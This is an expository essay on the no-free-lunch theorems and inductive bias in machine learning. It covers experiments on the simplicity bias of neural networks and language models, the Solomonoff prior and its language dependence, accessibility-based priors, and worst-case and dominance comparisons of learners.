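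Wilson also describes a direct test of whether a model's initial assumptions match real labels. It uses the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the observed labels before it has learned from them. This probability fell as researchers altered more of the labels, both for an image network and for a Gaussian process, a very different, classical statistical method. This is what one would expect if real problems share structure that quite different learners can use.

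In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues combined two image networks. GoogLeNet is small and does well on the CIFAR photographs but poorly on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The bigger ViT-B/16 is better on ImageNet and worse on CIFAR. They took a weighted average of the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the bigger one, and the combination did well on both collections. Because both contain photographs, the result is weaker evidence about unrelated problems than the tables are.

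### Simple sequences in language models

The last group of experiments concerns language models, which predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Goldblum and colleagues built number sequences from short formulas that contain only addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position $i$ in the sequence. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of its shortest formula. They then measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned to each sequence, cutting all sequences to 30 digits for a fair comparison.

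On average, the probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than a much smaller version did.

GPT-3's preference could have come from the large amount of human writing it was trained on, so the researchers repeated the experiment with an untrained version of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random parameters. They had it generate ten-digit sequences of zeros and ones, and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. A constant sequence has complexity 1, and 0101010101 has complexity 2.

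Of the 1,024 such sequences, only 52 repeat a block of five digits or fewer, so a uniform distribution would produce one of these about 5% of the time. Untrained GPT-2 models strongly favoured the sequences with short blocks, and trained ones did so even more. The untrained models could also continue low-complexity sequences better than chance. The equal-average theorem requires their average accuracy over all 1,024 sequences to be exactly one half.

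The experiment with untrained models, like the work of Mingard and colleagues on random networks, shows only what bias a learner starts with. It becomes evidence about real problems when combined with the results on labels, which indicate that this bias is useful. The match between the bias and real problems may not be a coincidence, since people kept using this type of network because it worked on real data.

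### Structure that a learner can find

A target can have a short description and still be too hard for anyone to learn. An encryption program can turn a short key into millions of bits that no practical method can distinguish from coin flips. The program and the key together are a short description of those bits, so the bits have low Kolmogorov complexity, but a learner without the key predicts them no better than chance. Structure is therefore relevant to comparing real learners only if they can find it with limited computing time.

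*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) leaves time limits out of its theory and refers readers to other work on them, including a 2026 paper by Finzi and colleagues. The experiments on labels avoid the difficulty because an ordinary network found the short description by ordinary training. At least one practical learner could therefore use whatever structure the labels had.

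### Where the structure might come from

One proposed source of this shared structure is physics. Known physical laws are local, meaning that influences pass between neighbouring places, and they are the same everywhere, which is a kind of symmetry. These two features make targets much easier to learn.

Locality and symmetry can turn a hopeless learning problem into an easy one. For example, someone might use today's rain in sixteen villages in a ring around a lake to predict whether it will rain in one of them tomorrow. There are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ patterns of rain, and hence $2^{65536}$ possible rules, a number with almost 20,000 digits. If only the village itself and its two neighbours matter, there are eight relevant patterns and $2^8 = 256$ rules. If it also makes no difference which of the two neighbours had rain, only 64 rules are left. If the same rule also applies in every village,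 each day provides sixteen examples of it, though real weather is less regular than this.

Such regularities also have short descriptions. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art image network from 2022 that fits in 280 characters of code, and note that a few more lines can express symmetries such as shifts and rotations.

People also select the problems. When Wolpert speculated about calculating the distribution of learning problems, he listed human psychology alongside the laws of physics. Hospitals collect X-rays to predict pneumonia, not patients' phone numbers. People invented categories such as "bird" and "truck" and can recognise them at a glance, so human brains already do what the learner has to do. A dataset on which no method beat guessing would be unlikely to become a standard test.

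If the structure comes from physics, we should expect it in almost any question about nature, but if it comes from how people select problems, it could disappear when they pose other kinds. Cryptographers, for example, try to make messages that no learner can read without the key, and a uniform distribution may be a good approximation for those messages. The experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, because people selected all of the datasets.

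### Past problems and the next one

All this evidence comes from problems that people have already met. *Do you believe in induction?*, a blog post about a talk by Provost, points out that good performance on the last 100 learning problems may be no guide to the next one. The post compares belief in a good general-purpose learner to belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. We can't prove that either, but we can believe it for inductive reasons. Giraud-Carrier also accepts induction. He calls its validity the fundamental assumption of science, and adds that without it we would worry about every bridge we step on.

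As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain, Hume first argued that logic alone can't show that induction will work, because induction could fail without contradiction. The no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical version of this argument. Hume then argued that experience can't show it either, because inferring future success from past success is itself induction. The experiments of Goldblum and colleagues don't overcome this second objection.

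Ebtekar and colleagues formalized this as a theorem about learning from past problems. Suppose that a learner faces $N$ problems in sequence, each with $n$ inputs and $k$ possible labels, so that each has one of $k^n$ possible targets. Suppose also, very generously, that the learner sees the complete target after each problem. After $m$ problems, there are $k^{(N-m)n}$ possible sequences of remaining targets. Each possible target comes next in exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ of these sequences.

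Suppose four cooks each make a hot bowl and a cold one. Each cook has four possible targets (TT, TN, NT and NN), where the first letter stands for the hot bowl and the second for the cold one. If the first two cooks are both TN, the other two can turn out in 16 ways. The third cook has each of the four targets in four of those ways, so TN is no more common among the third cook's possibilities than it was before the first two cooks were known.

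The proof assigns a number to each possible target and treats the whole series of problems as a single, larger target that maps each problem in the series to the number of its target. The ordinary counting argument then applies.

Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that past experience can't be the ultimate justification for an inductive bias, and the theorem supports this. They also write that past problems "tell us nothing" about the next function, which is true only in the sense that past problems don't logically rule out any possible next function. To conclude that they shouldn't affect our expectations, one has to give all the remaining possibilities equal weight. This is the same disputed assumption, applied to whole problems instead of single labels.

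Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to examine the claim that animals have a good inductive bias because natural selection gave it to them. In an infinite population, each creature computes a fixed function that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day the creatures are tested on one number, and only those that return the same number survive. The first three tests are 4, 8 and 11. The question is whether the survivors do better than chance on a new number on the fourth day.

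If all functions were equally common in the starting population, selection doesn't make the surviving creatures any better on new numbers. They all handle 4, 8 and 11 correctly, but their answers to any other number are still spread evenly over the 19 possibilities, so only one in 19 survives the fourth day.

A very small initial bias is enough to change this. Suppose 1% of the creatures always return the number they receive, and the other 99% are spread evenly over all functions. Only one in $19^3 = 6{,}859$ of the evenly spread creatures survives the first three days, so the 1% make up almost 99% of the survivors, and nearly all the survivors pass the fourth test. If another 1% had started out returning the right answer for 4, 8 and 11 and a wrong one for everything else, only about half of the survivors would pass. Both groups survive the first three days, so the share of survivors that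 pass the fourth test depends on how common each group was at the start.

Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution did not start from a uniform population. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices, so functions that a simple circuit can compute would have been more common from the beginning. This plausibly explains how learning got started, but it can't justify induction to a sceptic, because it relies on chemistry, which people know about through induction.

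Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it "highly implausible" that the use of learning algorithms relies on any such general claim about the world, whether that the world is friendly to learning or that one distribution governs all problems. Instead, each application relies on its own assumptions, for example that next month's X-rays will resemble last month's. Supporting these assumptions requires further assumptions, so the justification becomes an endless regress instead of a circle. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds a regress of specific assumptions less troubling than one enormous assumption that nobody can test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter, but they point out that relying on specific assumptions is closer to how researchers actually justify their conclusions.

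### Empirical and a priori comparisons

Wolpert would accept most of the evidence about real problems, since he doesn't think their distribution is uniform either. In the paper on meta-induction, he writes that science relies heavily on the assumption that if a theory has predicted new experiments well, it will continue to. Cross-validation applies the same assumption to learning algorithms, and he describes both uses of it as very successful.

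He denies that any of this amounts to a formal justification. He gives an example in which cross-validation and anti-cross-validation each choose between two learners. One learner always predicts the more common label in the training data, and the other always predicts the less common one.

Suppose only two targets are possible, one where all bowls are tasty and one where none are, and they are equally likely. Cross-validation is then always right and anti-cross-validation is always wrong. By the equal-average theorem, anti-cross-validation must do better than chance under some other prior. Cross-validation does worse than chance under that prior, since the two procedures always give opposite predictions here. Neither prior is uniform, so both fit the weak assumption.

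The experiments answer part of this. They reject uniform labels, and they also suggest how real labels differ from uniform ones, since networks with short descriptions fitted the labels in most of the datasets. That is a rough version of the strong assumption, and it favours some learners over others. But it is an empirical finding, so it can't be the formal justification that Wolpert asks for.

The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. In an a priori comparison of learners, we ask what we can say before we have observed anything. In an empirical comparison, we ask which learner will make fewer mistakes on problems like those people have met, and we take ordinary induction for granted, as people do in medicine and engineering. The evidence is relevant to the empirical comparison. The uniform average is a poor baseline for that comparison because it gives almost all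 its weight to labellings unlike those in the datasets that researchers have examined.

The evidence can't support either side in the a priori comparison. Someone who gives equal weight to every possible series of problems can accept every result in this section and still expect the next target to be random. But a sceptic who uses the circularity objection to defend equal weights has to apply it consistently. The objection counts just as much against expecting a bridge to hold or a medicine to work, and it gives no reason to think the next problem will have random labels.

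Even if we accept induction, we can't be sure how far these results extend, because the tables and photographs are not a random sample of the problems people face, and nobody knows how common each kind of problem is. A hospital choosing between two programs for reading X-rays would learn more from testing both on a few thousand of its own X-rays than from all the datasets above. It would still have to assume that next year's patients will resemble this year's.

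## Weighting problems by simplicity instead

Labels in real datasets tend to have short descriptions, unlike uniformly drawn labels, which almost never do. One response is to give a learning problem more weight the shorter its description is. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. The Solomonoff prior is the best-developed alternative to equal weights. Its supporters see it as a precise version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

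### A mixture of programs

The Solomonoff prior of a sequence is the probability that a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, produces output beginning with that sequence when its program is chosen by coin flips. The chance that the first ten flips spell out one particular ten-bit program is $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024. For a program of $\ell$ bits it is $2^{-\ell}$, so every extra bit halves the chance.

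A program may also use further coin flips while it runs, for example to print "tasty" nine times out of ten. Each program $i$ therefore gives each sequence $x$ some probability $\nu_i(x)$, and the prior is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell_i}\,\nu_i(x).$$

No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. The predicted probability of a next outcome is the value of $M$ for the sequence with that outcome appended, divided by its value for the sequence so far.

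Suppose a toy computer has only three programs. The table shows what each contributes to $M$ as tasty bowls (T) come in.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of $M$(T) | Share of $M$(TT) | Share of $M$(TTT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always T | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| TN repeated | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin flips | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 | 1/256 |
| Total | | | 11/64 | 17/128 | 33/256 |

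After one tasty bowl, the next is tasty with probability $\frac{17}{128}\big/\frac{11}{64} = 17/22$, or about 0.77. After two, the probability is 33/34, or about 0.97. The real prior works the same way, but with infinitely many programs.

### What a 100-bit program costs

The usual measure of error for predictions that are probabilities is log loss, the same $-\log q$ as in Goldblum and colleagues' cross-entropy, but in bits and added up instead of averaged. A prediction of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a confident correct prediction has a loss of almost zero. The probabilities multiply over a sequence, so the losses add up to $-\log_2$ of the probability assigned to the whole sequence.

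Researchers call the components of such a mixture experts. Since $M(x)$ is a sum of terms that are never negative, it is at least as large as any one of them. For an expert with weight $w_i$, this means $M(x) \ge w_i\,\nu_i(x)$. Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides gives

$$L(M,x) - L(\nu_i,x) \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{w_i},$$

where $L$ is the total log loss. The left side is the regret against that expert, the extra loss from using the mixture instead.

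A 100-bit program has a weight of $2^{-100}$, so the regret against it is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is. Over a million outcomes, that is at most 0.0001 bits per outcome. If the program predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty, its loss is zero, and the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits. Each outcome to which the mixture gave a probability of 1/2 or less adds at least one bit to that loss, so there can be at most 100 such outcomes. But over only 50 outcomes the bound is useless, because giving every outcome a probability of 1/2 would lead to a loss of only 50 bits.

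One of the experts copies coin flips to the output, which amounts to using the state-uniform prior. If that program takes 10 bits, then someone who uses the Solomonoff prior in a world of fair coin flips loses at most 10 bits more than someone who assumed such a world from the start. The loss from the opposite mistake can grow without limit, because someone who uses the state-uniform prior when every bowl is tasty loses one bit per bowl.

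The bound holds for every sequence, so it needs no assumption about the source. But it doesn't guarantee good predictions, since all the experts may do badly.

### Learners no longer tie

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) replace equal weights with the prior, so that algorithms no longer all have the same average performance. They object to equal weights because, if the sky has been blue for the last 1,000 years, a uniform prior over its possible colours still makes green as likely as blue tomorrow.

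They proved that with two labels, a fixed number of unseen inputs and a large enough total number of inputs, some learner has an average error below 1/2 under a normalised Solomonoff prior. Suppose a learner has tasted all but two of a huge number of bowls. If all of them were tasty, it answers T for both remaining bowls. Four targets fit the data. The weight of "always tasty" stays above a fixed level however many bowls there are, while the other three targets have exceptions at particular bowls, and their weights shrink towards zero as the number of bowls grows. The learner is therefore nearly always right when every bowl it has tasted was tasty. In all other cases it gives whichever fixed answer has the lower expected error, which is at most 1/2, so its overall average is below 1/2. A learner that always gives the opposite answers has an average above 1/2.

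The advantage may be tiny, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak". They have a more useful one for a learner that picks the simplest function that fits its training data. If coin flips decide which inputs go into the training data, its error on the others is at most roughly

$$\frac{2K}{\theta n},$$

where $K$ is the complexity of the target in bits, $n$ is the number of inputs and $\theta$ is the share used for training, which should be small. For a 1,000-bit target, a million inputs and a training share of one tenth, that is 2%. For a random target, $K$ is about as large as $n$, and the bound is worthless.

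Choosing the training examples by coin flips matters. Suppose the sixteen four-digit binary numbers are labelled by their first digit, and the learner trains on the first eight. All eight labels are 0, so the simplest function that fits them is probably "always 0", which is wrong on every remaining number. A random selection would almost certainly include some numbers that start with 1.

Lattimore and Hutter admit that no program can compute the prior or this learner exactly, and they suggest ordinary compression software as an approximation. The full bound also contains constants of around 100 to 500 bits, which are negligible with a million inputs but far too large with sixteen.

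### Nineteen points

So far "simple" has meant "short in some programming language". Ebtekar and colleagues show how much this definition leaves open, using the functions from their model of evolution. These functions map whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and arithmetic wraps around at 19, as hours do at 12. If the data are $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, what is $f(0)$?

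About 288 quintillion functions fit the data. Two of them are

$$f_1(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11).$$

They agree only at 4, 8 and 11, where one of the brackets is zero. For $f(0)$, the first gives 0 and the second gives 9.

Most people would choose $f_1$, but it's hard to say why. Class size doesn't settle the matter, because it depends on how we define the class. The 361 straight lines are less likely to fit the data by luck than the 130,321 functions of the cubic type, but $f_2$ also belongs to a class of 361, the functions $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. A preference for low powers of $x$ isn't a reliable rule either. The function that is 0 up to $x = 9$ and 10 after that is easy to describe, yet as a polynomial it needs at least the tenth power, because it is zero at ten points.

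A better argument is that $f_2$ looks tailored to the data. There are 969 ways to choose three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the nineteen, and each gives a cubic $x + (x-a)(x-b)(x-c)$. One of these cubics would have fitted whichever three numbers had come up. If $f_1$ has half the weight and the 969 cubics share the other half equally, then $f_1$ is 969 times as likely as $f_2$ after the three observations.

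Suppose someone's language has $f_2$ as its basic function. In that language, $f_1$ is written as $f_2(x) - (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, which is one of 969 functions of the form $f_2(x) - (x-a)(x-b)(x-c)$. The same argument then makes $f_2$ 969 times as likely as $f_1$. This is Goodman's problem with "green" and "grue" again, and the mathematics alone gives no reason to prefer either language.

### Choosing the language

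Supporters of the Solomonoff prior reply that switching languages changes complexity by at most a constant. The constant is the length of an interpreter, a program that lets one universal computer run programs written for another. If the interpreter is 500 bits long, the regret bound rises by at most 500 bits, however long the sequence is.

But nothing limits the length of the interpreter. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that if the shortest program for a sequence has more than $m$ bits, there is no guarantee of even one correct prediction in the first $m$ steps. They also prove that mixing a universal prior with any other computable prior gives another universal prior. So let $\lambda$ be the state-uniform prior and consider

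$$M'(x) = \left(1-2^{-1000}\right)\lambda(x) + 2^{-1000}M(x).$$

This is the Solomonoff prior for some language. After 990 tasty bowls in a row, someone who uses it still gives the next bowl a probability of only about 1/2 of being tasty. If "always tasty" takes 20 bits in the original language, $M$ starts to dominate the predictions only after about 1,020 tasty bowls. Until then, this version of the simplicity prior is practically the same as the equal weights it was meant to replace.

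A bad prior does more damage to an agent that acts than to one that only predicts, because a predictor sees the outcomes whatever it predicted. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses a universal prior over environments to choose its actions. Leike and Hutter construct a version of AIXI that starts with a strong belief that any departure from a certain routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as the agent expects some reward from the routine, it never departs from it, so it never discovers that the belief is false.

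*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* concedes that for any short sequence and any continuation, some universal computer predicts that continuation, but it treats this as a problem for short sequences only. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is less reassured, because every sequence anyone has observed is finite, and two such priors can differ by any factor on a given finite sequence. On some infinite sequences, their predictions never converge to each other.

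One could instead exclude strange languages by requiring a short interpreter in some standard language, but Leike and Hutter note that this only moves the choice to the standard language. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural standard language by having universal computers simulate each other at random, with short interpreters more likely. Müller hoped this process would converge to a stable distribution over computers, but no such distribution exists.

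### Predictions that no computer can make

Calculating $M(x)$ requires knowing which programs eventually print $x$. Some programs run for a very long time before printing anything, others run forever, and no general procedure can tell the two apart.

A better design can't solve this problem, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963, in a critique of Carnap's inductive logic. He constructed such a sequence by running the predictor on the outcomes so far at each step and choosing as the next outcome whichever one the predictor gave the lower probability, or T if the two were equal.

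Against Laplace's rule, this construction produces TNTNTN... The rule gives the first T a probability of 1/2, the following N 1/3, the next T 1/2 again, and the next N 2/5. In general, the actual outcome never gets a probability above 1/2, so the predictor loses at least one bit at every step. A program that carries out the construction can print the same sequence and loses nothing. Adding that program to the predictor's list of experts would not solve the problem, because the enlarged predictor would have its own bad sequence.

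The Solomonoff predictor has bounded regret against every computable predictor only because no computer can run Putnam's construction against it. A computer can produce approximations that converge to the Solomonoff predictor's predictions, but there is no general way to tell how close the latest approximation is.

Weighting by simplicity might still serve as an ideal that real learners approximate. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a way to run all programs in parallel, giving each program of $n$ bits a share $2^{-n}$ of the computing time. This competes well with every expert that is both short and fast, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the expert's length. A 100-bit expert that runs in one second on its own would need $2^{100}$ seconds, or about $4\times10^{22}$ years. So competing with a 100-bit expert may require little extra data but an impossible amount of computing time.

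The philosopher Sven Neth combines the two difficulties in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). Defenders answer the worry about language by saying that the predictions converge in the long run, and the worry about computability by pointing to approximations. But no computable approximation has the long-run behaviour of the original, so they can't give both answers. Sterkenburg adds that any computable learner counts as an approximation for some choice of language and time limit. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore doesn't favour any particular learner.

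This dilemma seems to rule out treating the Solomonoff prior as a neutral standard for practical learners. Some approximation in an ordinary language could still be useful, but we would have to justify it by how it performs, since the theorem about the ideal no longer applies.

### What the simplicity preference assumes

The regret bound, like the bound Goldblum and colleagues used, holds for any positive weights, not only those based on program length. Someone could give a long, 100-bit program a weight of 1/4 and divide the rest among all other programs, and the regret against each would still be finite.

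Sterkenburg uses this to question the connection with Occam's razor. The predictor succeeds in the long run because no program has zero weight, and it isn't clear what simplicity adds to that explanation. He also cites a theorem that feeding universal computers flips of a biased coin gives exactly the same collection of priors, although programs of equal length then no longer have equal weights. Simplicity is therefore one of many ways to describe these priors.

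Some preference for short programs is unavoidable, since at most 1,000 programs can each have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, and nearly all long programs must have far less. But this is true of every prior over programs in every language, so it doesn't determine which programs should get the large weights. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language. For example, a prior that gives $f_2$ a weight of 1/4 corresponds to a language in which $f_2$ has a two-bit name.

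Other measures of simplicity, such as the number of adjustable parameters, have the same weakness. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which are very simple by that measure because their only parameter is $\alpha$. But for any number of suitably chosen points, some value of $\alpha$ will fit them, whatever their labels, so a good fit is no evidence that the curve will predict anything.

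Lattimore and Hutter accept that their prior is biased, but call the bias universal because it doesn't favour one kind of structured problem over another. That claim is hard to maintain on finite data, where the choice of language can favour $f_1$ or $f_2$. The idea that rules that are simple in our usual languages are more likely to be true is a substantive assumption that needs a defence.

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several defences of weighting problems by simplicity. One is that the world itself is simple, which is a very strong metaphysical claim. The success of machine learning might be evidence for it, but that argument would be circular, because the claim is supposed to explain the success. Another defence is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. A more modest defence relies on facts about particular fields, such as the statistical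 regularities of photographs. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of standard networks suits images but is less suited to tabular data. That finding is in some tension with Goldblum and colleagues' success with tabular data, and is a reason to check the assumption separately for each kind of problem.

Equal weights are a substantive assumption too. Data can correct a Solomonoff prior if it is wrong, but can never correct the state-uniform prior. This is a good reason to prefer a prior that gives every program some weight, but a much weaker reason to base those weights on program length.

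### From simple to accessible

Ebtekar and colleagues propose abandoning absolute simplicity. Following an idea of Schurz's, they ask which prediction methods are accessible, meaning available to someone with certain information. A program containing next year's football results would predict them perfectly, but nobody can write it now, so a learner shouldn't be faulted for failing to match it.

They measure how accessible something is by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. For the text of *Hamlet*, this could be the whole play, a compressed file, a command that downloads it, or just the words "Text of Hamlet" for a reader who knows where to find a copy. The same text can therefore be more accessible to one person than to another.

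In the formal version, a universal computer can read background information, $q$, while it runs, such as a snapshot of the internet and all the learner's software. Feeding the computer coin flips as before gives a new prior, $M^q$, which favours programs that are short given $q$. Hutter had made a similar suggestion in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), where prior knowledge goes on an extra input tape.

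The main theorem compares $M^q$ with the predictor $\mu_p$ that results from running any program $p$. For every sequence $x$,

$$L(M^q,x) - L(\mu_p,x) \;\le\; \log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + c.$$

Here $M^{p,q}$ is the prior of someone who has both $p$ and $q$, and $c$ depends only on the choice of computer. The logarithm measures how much information about the data the program $p$ contains that $q$ does not. A rival can therefore beat $M^q$ only to the extent that its code contains such information.

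The proof has two steps. First, someone who has $p$ can run it, so $M^p(x)$ is at least a fixed fraction of $\mu_p(x)$. Second, someone who also has $q$ can ignore it, so $M^{p,q}(x)$ is at least a fixed fraction of $M^p(x)$. The logarithms of these two fractions contribute to $c$.

This bound is sharper than the one based on program length. Suppose a rival's code contains a billion random digits that carry no information about $x$. The older bound allows the rival an advantage of billions of bits, but the digits add almost nothing to the advantage allowed here. A rival whose code includes the football results can still win by a large margin.

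A second theorem shows that nobody can deliberately produce such a rival from $q$ alone. If a designer writes $r$ bits of new instructions and uses them with $q$ and any number of coin flips to generate a program, that program contains on average at most about $r$ bits of additional information about the data. A designer who writes 200 bits of instructions can therefore expect to gain at most about 200 bits plus a constant over $M^q$.

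The proposal also gives a new answer to the nineteen-point example. An ordinary program can settle on $f_1$ after the first observation, $f(4)=4$, but we have no accessible way to single out $f_2$ until the numbers 4, 8 and 11 have all appeared. Ebtekar and colleagues think this makes $f_1$ the better guess.

The theorem is about log loss, whereas the equal-average theorem counts mistakes. If a predictor must answer T or N rather than give probabilities, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which the predictor based on $M^q$ is wrong every time. Either "always T" or "always N" is right at least half the time on that sequence, even though both programs are short and contain almost no information about it. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that their bound fails in this setting, but they consider such sequences unnatural because constructing one requires $M^q$, which no computer can calculate.

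### Where the arbitrary choice goes

The new proposal is mathematically close to the old one. If the background information is finite, one can build it into the computer. The result, as Ebtekar and colleagues write, "is then just classical Solomonoff induction" on a different machine, so choosing $q$ is a way of choosing a language.

It is a better way, though, because we can find out what information a hospital had when it trained its program for reading X-rays, while nobody could say which language is the natural one. A preference for $f_1$ then follows from facts about the people who hold it. But someone who had grown up with $f_2$ as a basic function would have different background information, and the theorem would apply just as well to their preference for $f_2$.

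The constant $c$ still depends on the underlying computer, and for a strange enough computer it could exceed any amount of data people will ever have. Ebtekar and colleagues propose that everyone agree on a simple reference computer and put their preferred languages into $q$. That is sensible, but agreement among people with similar backgrounds can't show that their shared starting point is neutral.

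The arrangement of information also matters. Ebtekar and colleagues refer to Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. The library is useless as a source because directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book itself. If a librarian put *Hamlet* on an altar, it would become easy to find, even though the library would contain the same books.

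One must also decide what counts as background and what as data. Suppose every breakfast so far has been tasty. If the earlier breakfasts are part of the sequence, the probability of a bad breakfast tomorrow approaches zero as their number grows. If they are part of the background $q$ and the sequence starts tomorrow, that probability stays above a fixed positive level, however many tasty breakfasts there have been. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that the first approach serves to limit the total loss over all breakfasts, and the second to limit the loss on the new sequence alone.

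Accessibility therefore mostly shifts the arbitrary choice elsewhere. Part of the choice of language now depends on what information the learner actually has, but we must still choose arbitrarily which computer to use, how to arrange the information, and where to draw the line between background and data.

More importantly, the weights have a different purpose. Lattimore and Hutter used them to set how much each target counts in an average, which raises the question of why targets should occur with those frequencies. Ebtekar and colleagues don't claim that they do, and they accept that $M^q$ may predict badly. Their weights limit how far the learner can fall behind each rival method on every sequence, without averaging over problems.

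## Comparing learners without averaging over problems

If a bound on how far a learner can fall behind its rivals holds for every sequence, it doesn't depend on how often each sequence occurs. We may therefore be able to compare learners without a prior over problems. We can ask whether a learner ever fails, whether another learner succeeds everywhere it does and elsewhere too, how far it can fall behind the best of several methods, or how well it uses the assumptions its user supplies. But these questions require other choices, such as which rival methods to include, and those choices can reintroduce bias.

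### Every learner fails somewhere

The existence theorem considers a single bad case for each learner instead of an average over problems. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) states it for two labels, $m$ training examples drawn at random, and more than $2m$ possible inputs. For every learner, there is a target and a distribution of inputs for which the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of an error of 1/8 or more, although another learner would make no mistakes on that target. Error is measured on fresh draws, which may include inputs the learner has already seen.

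The successful learner could be one that ignores the data and always gives the right rule, or it could be one that learns from the data. Suppose the learner has a list of 100 rules that includes the true one, and it picks any rule that fits all of 50 training examples. A rule with an error of 1/8 or more fits them all with probability at most $(7/8)^{50}$, or about 0.13%. There are at most 99 such rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits is less than 13%.

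The proof starts with $2m$ equally common inputs and ignores all others. The training examples cover at most $m$ of them, so at least half are unseen. By the pairing argument from the equal-average theorem, the learner is wrong about each unseen input for half of the $2^{2m}$ targets. Its expected error, averaged over these targets, is therefore at least $\frac12\cdot\frac12 = \frac14$, so its expected error on at least one target is 1/4 or more. If the learner's error on that target is at least 1/8 with probability $p$, its expected error is at most $p + (1-p)/8$. This bound must be at least 1/4, so $p$ is at least 1/7.

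The limit of 1/4 rises with the number of inputs. If there are $k$ times as many inputs as training examples, it becomes $\frac12 - \frac1{2k}$, which is 0.495 for $k = 100$.

This proof gives all targets equal weight only to show that a bad one exists. If the average mark in a class is 60, some pupil has a mark of at least 60, whether or not the pupils matter equally. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia present this step as an example of the "probabilistic method", which proves that something exists by showing that a random choice could produce it. The theorem is therefore not a claim about how common bad targets are. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) contains a formal version of the argument that a computer has checked.

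The theorem is little help in comparing learners, though, because good and bad learners alike fail on some problem. Ranking them by their worst problem doesn't help either. A learner that flips a coin has an expected off-training-set error of 1/2 on every target. Any other learner has the same average error over all targets, so if it does better than 1/2 on one target, it must do worse on another. Ranking by worst case would therefore put the coin above any learner that does better than 1/2 on some target.

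The result also depends on which targets are possible. Suppose a bowl is tasty if and only if its temperature is below some unknown limit. Under such a rule, a warm bowl can't be tasty if a colder one isn't, so the proof, which requires all possible labellings of $2m$ inputs, no longer works. Here 106 examples are enough to bring the error below 5% with 99% probability, however the temperatures are distributed. More generally, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that a class of rules is learnable in this sense exactly when there is a limit to the number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. This limit is called the class's VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension.

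Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that a learner needs prior knowledge about its task, which they express as a restricted class of rules. The theorem supports this, but it gives no reason to choose a limit on temperature over some other restriction.

### Better, but no best

Another way to avoid weights is to look for a learner that succeeds wherever another does and in other cases too. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) applies this standard to learners that predict an endless sequence one outcome at a time. In the simplest version, a learner succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

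Every learner has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always predicts the opposite of what the learner predicts. If the learner eventually stops making mistakes on a sequence, the twin eventually makes only mistakes on it, so the twin succeeds only on sequences where the learner fails.

Belot also proves that for every computable learner, another computable learner succeeds on all the same sequences and more. The construction uses a list of extra sequences that a single program can generate. A helper searches a growing part of this list for the first sequence that matches all the outcomes so far, and predicts that sequence's next outcome. If it finds no match, it copies the original learner.

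The improved learner counts its own mistakes, following the original while the count is even and the helper while it is odd. If it made infinitely many mistakes on some sequence, it would keep switching between the two, so both would also make infinitely many. It therefore succeeds wherever either of them does. To ensure that it succeeds somewhere the original fails, one can add to the list the sequence that contradicts the original's every prediction, as in Putnam's construction.

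For example, a learner that always predicts "tasty" succeeds on the sequences with finitely many bad bowls. Suppose the list contains only TNTNTN... On that sequence, the improved learner makes its only mistake on the second morning. But on TNTTTT..., the original learner makes one mistake and the improved learner makes two, on the second and fourth mornings.

If one learner makes fewer mistakes than another on some histories of a given length, it must make more on others, because both make the same total number of mistakes across all histories of that length. One learner can still be better without being worse anywhere, but only because a learner can make any finite number of mistakes and still count as successful.

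For any of Belot's learners there is a better one, so none is best, but some are still better than others, just as 7 is larger than 3 even though there is no largest whole number. The equal-average theorem instead gives all learners the same score. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that Belot's result conflicts with the claim that all learners are equivalent, even though both results rule out a universal learner.

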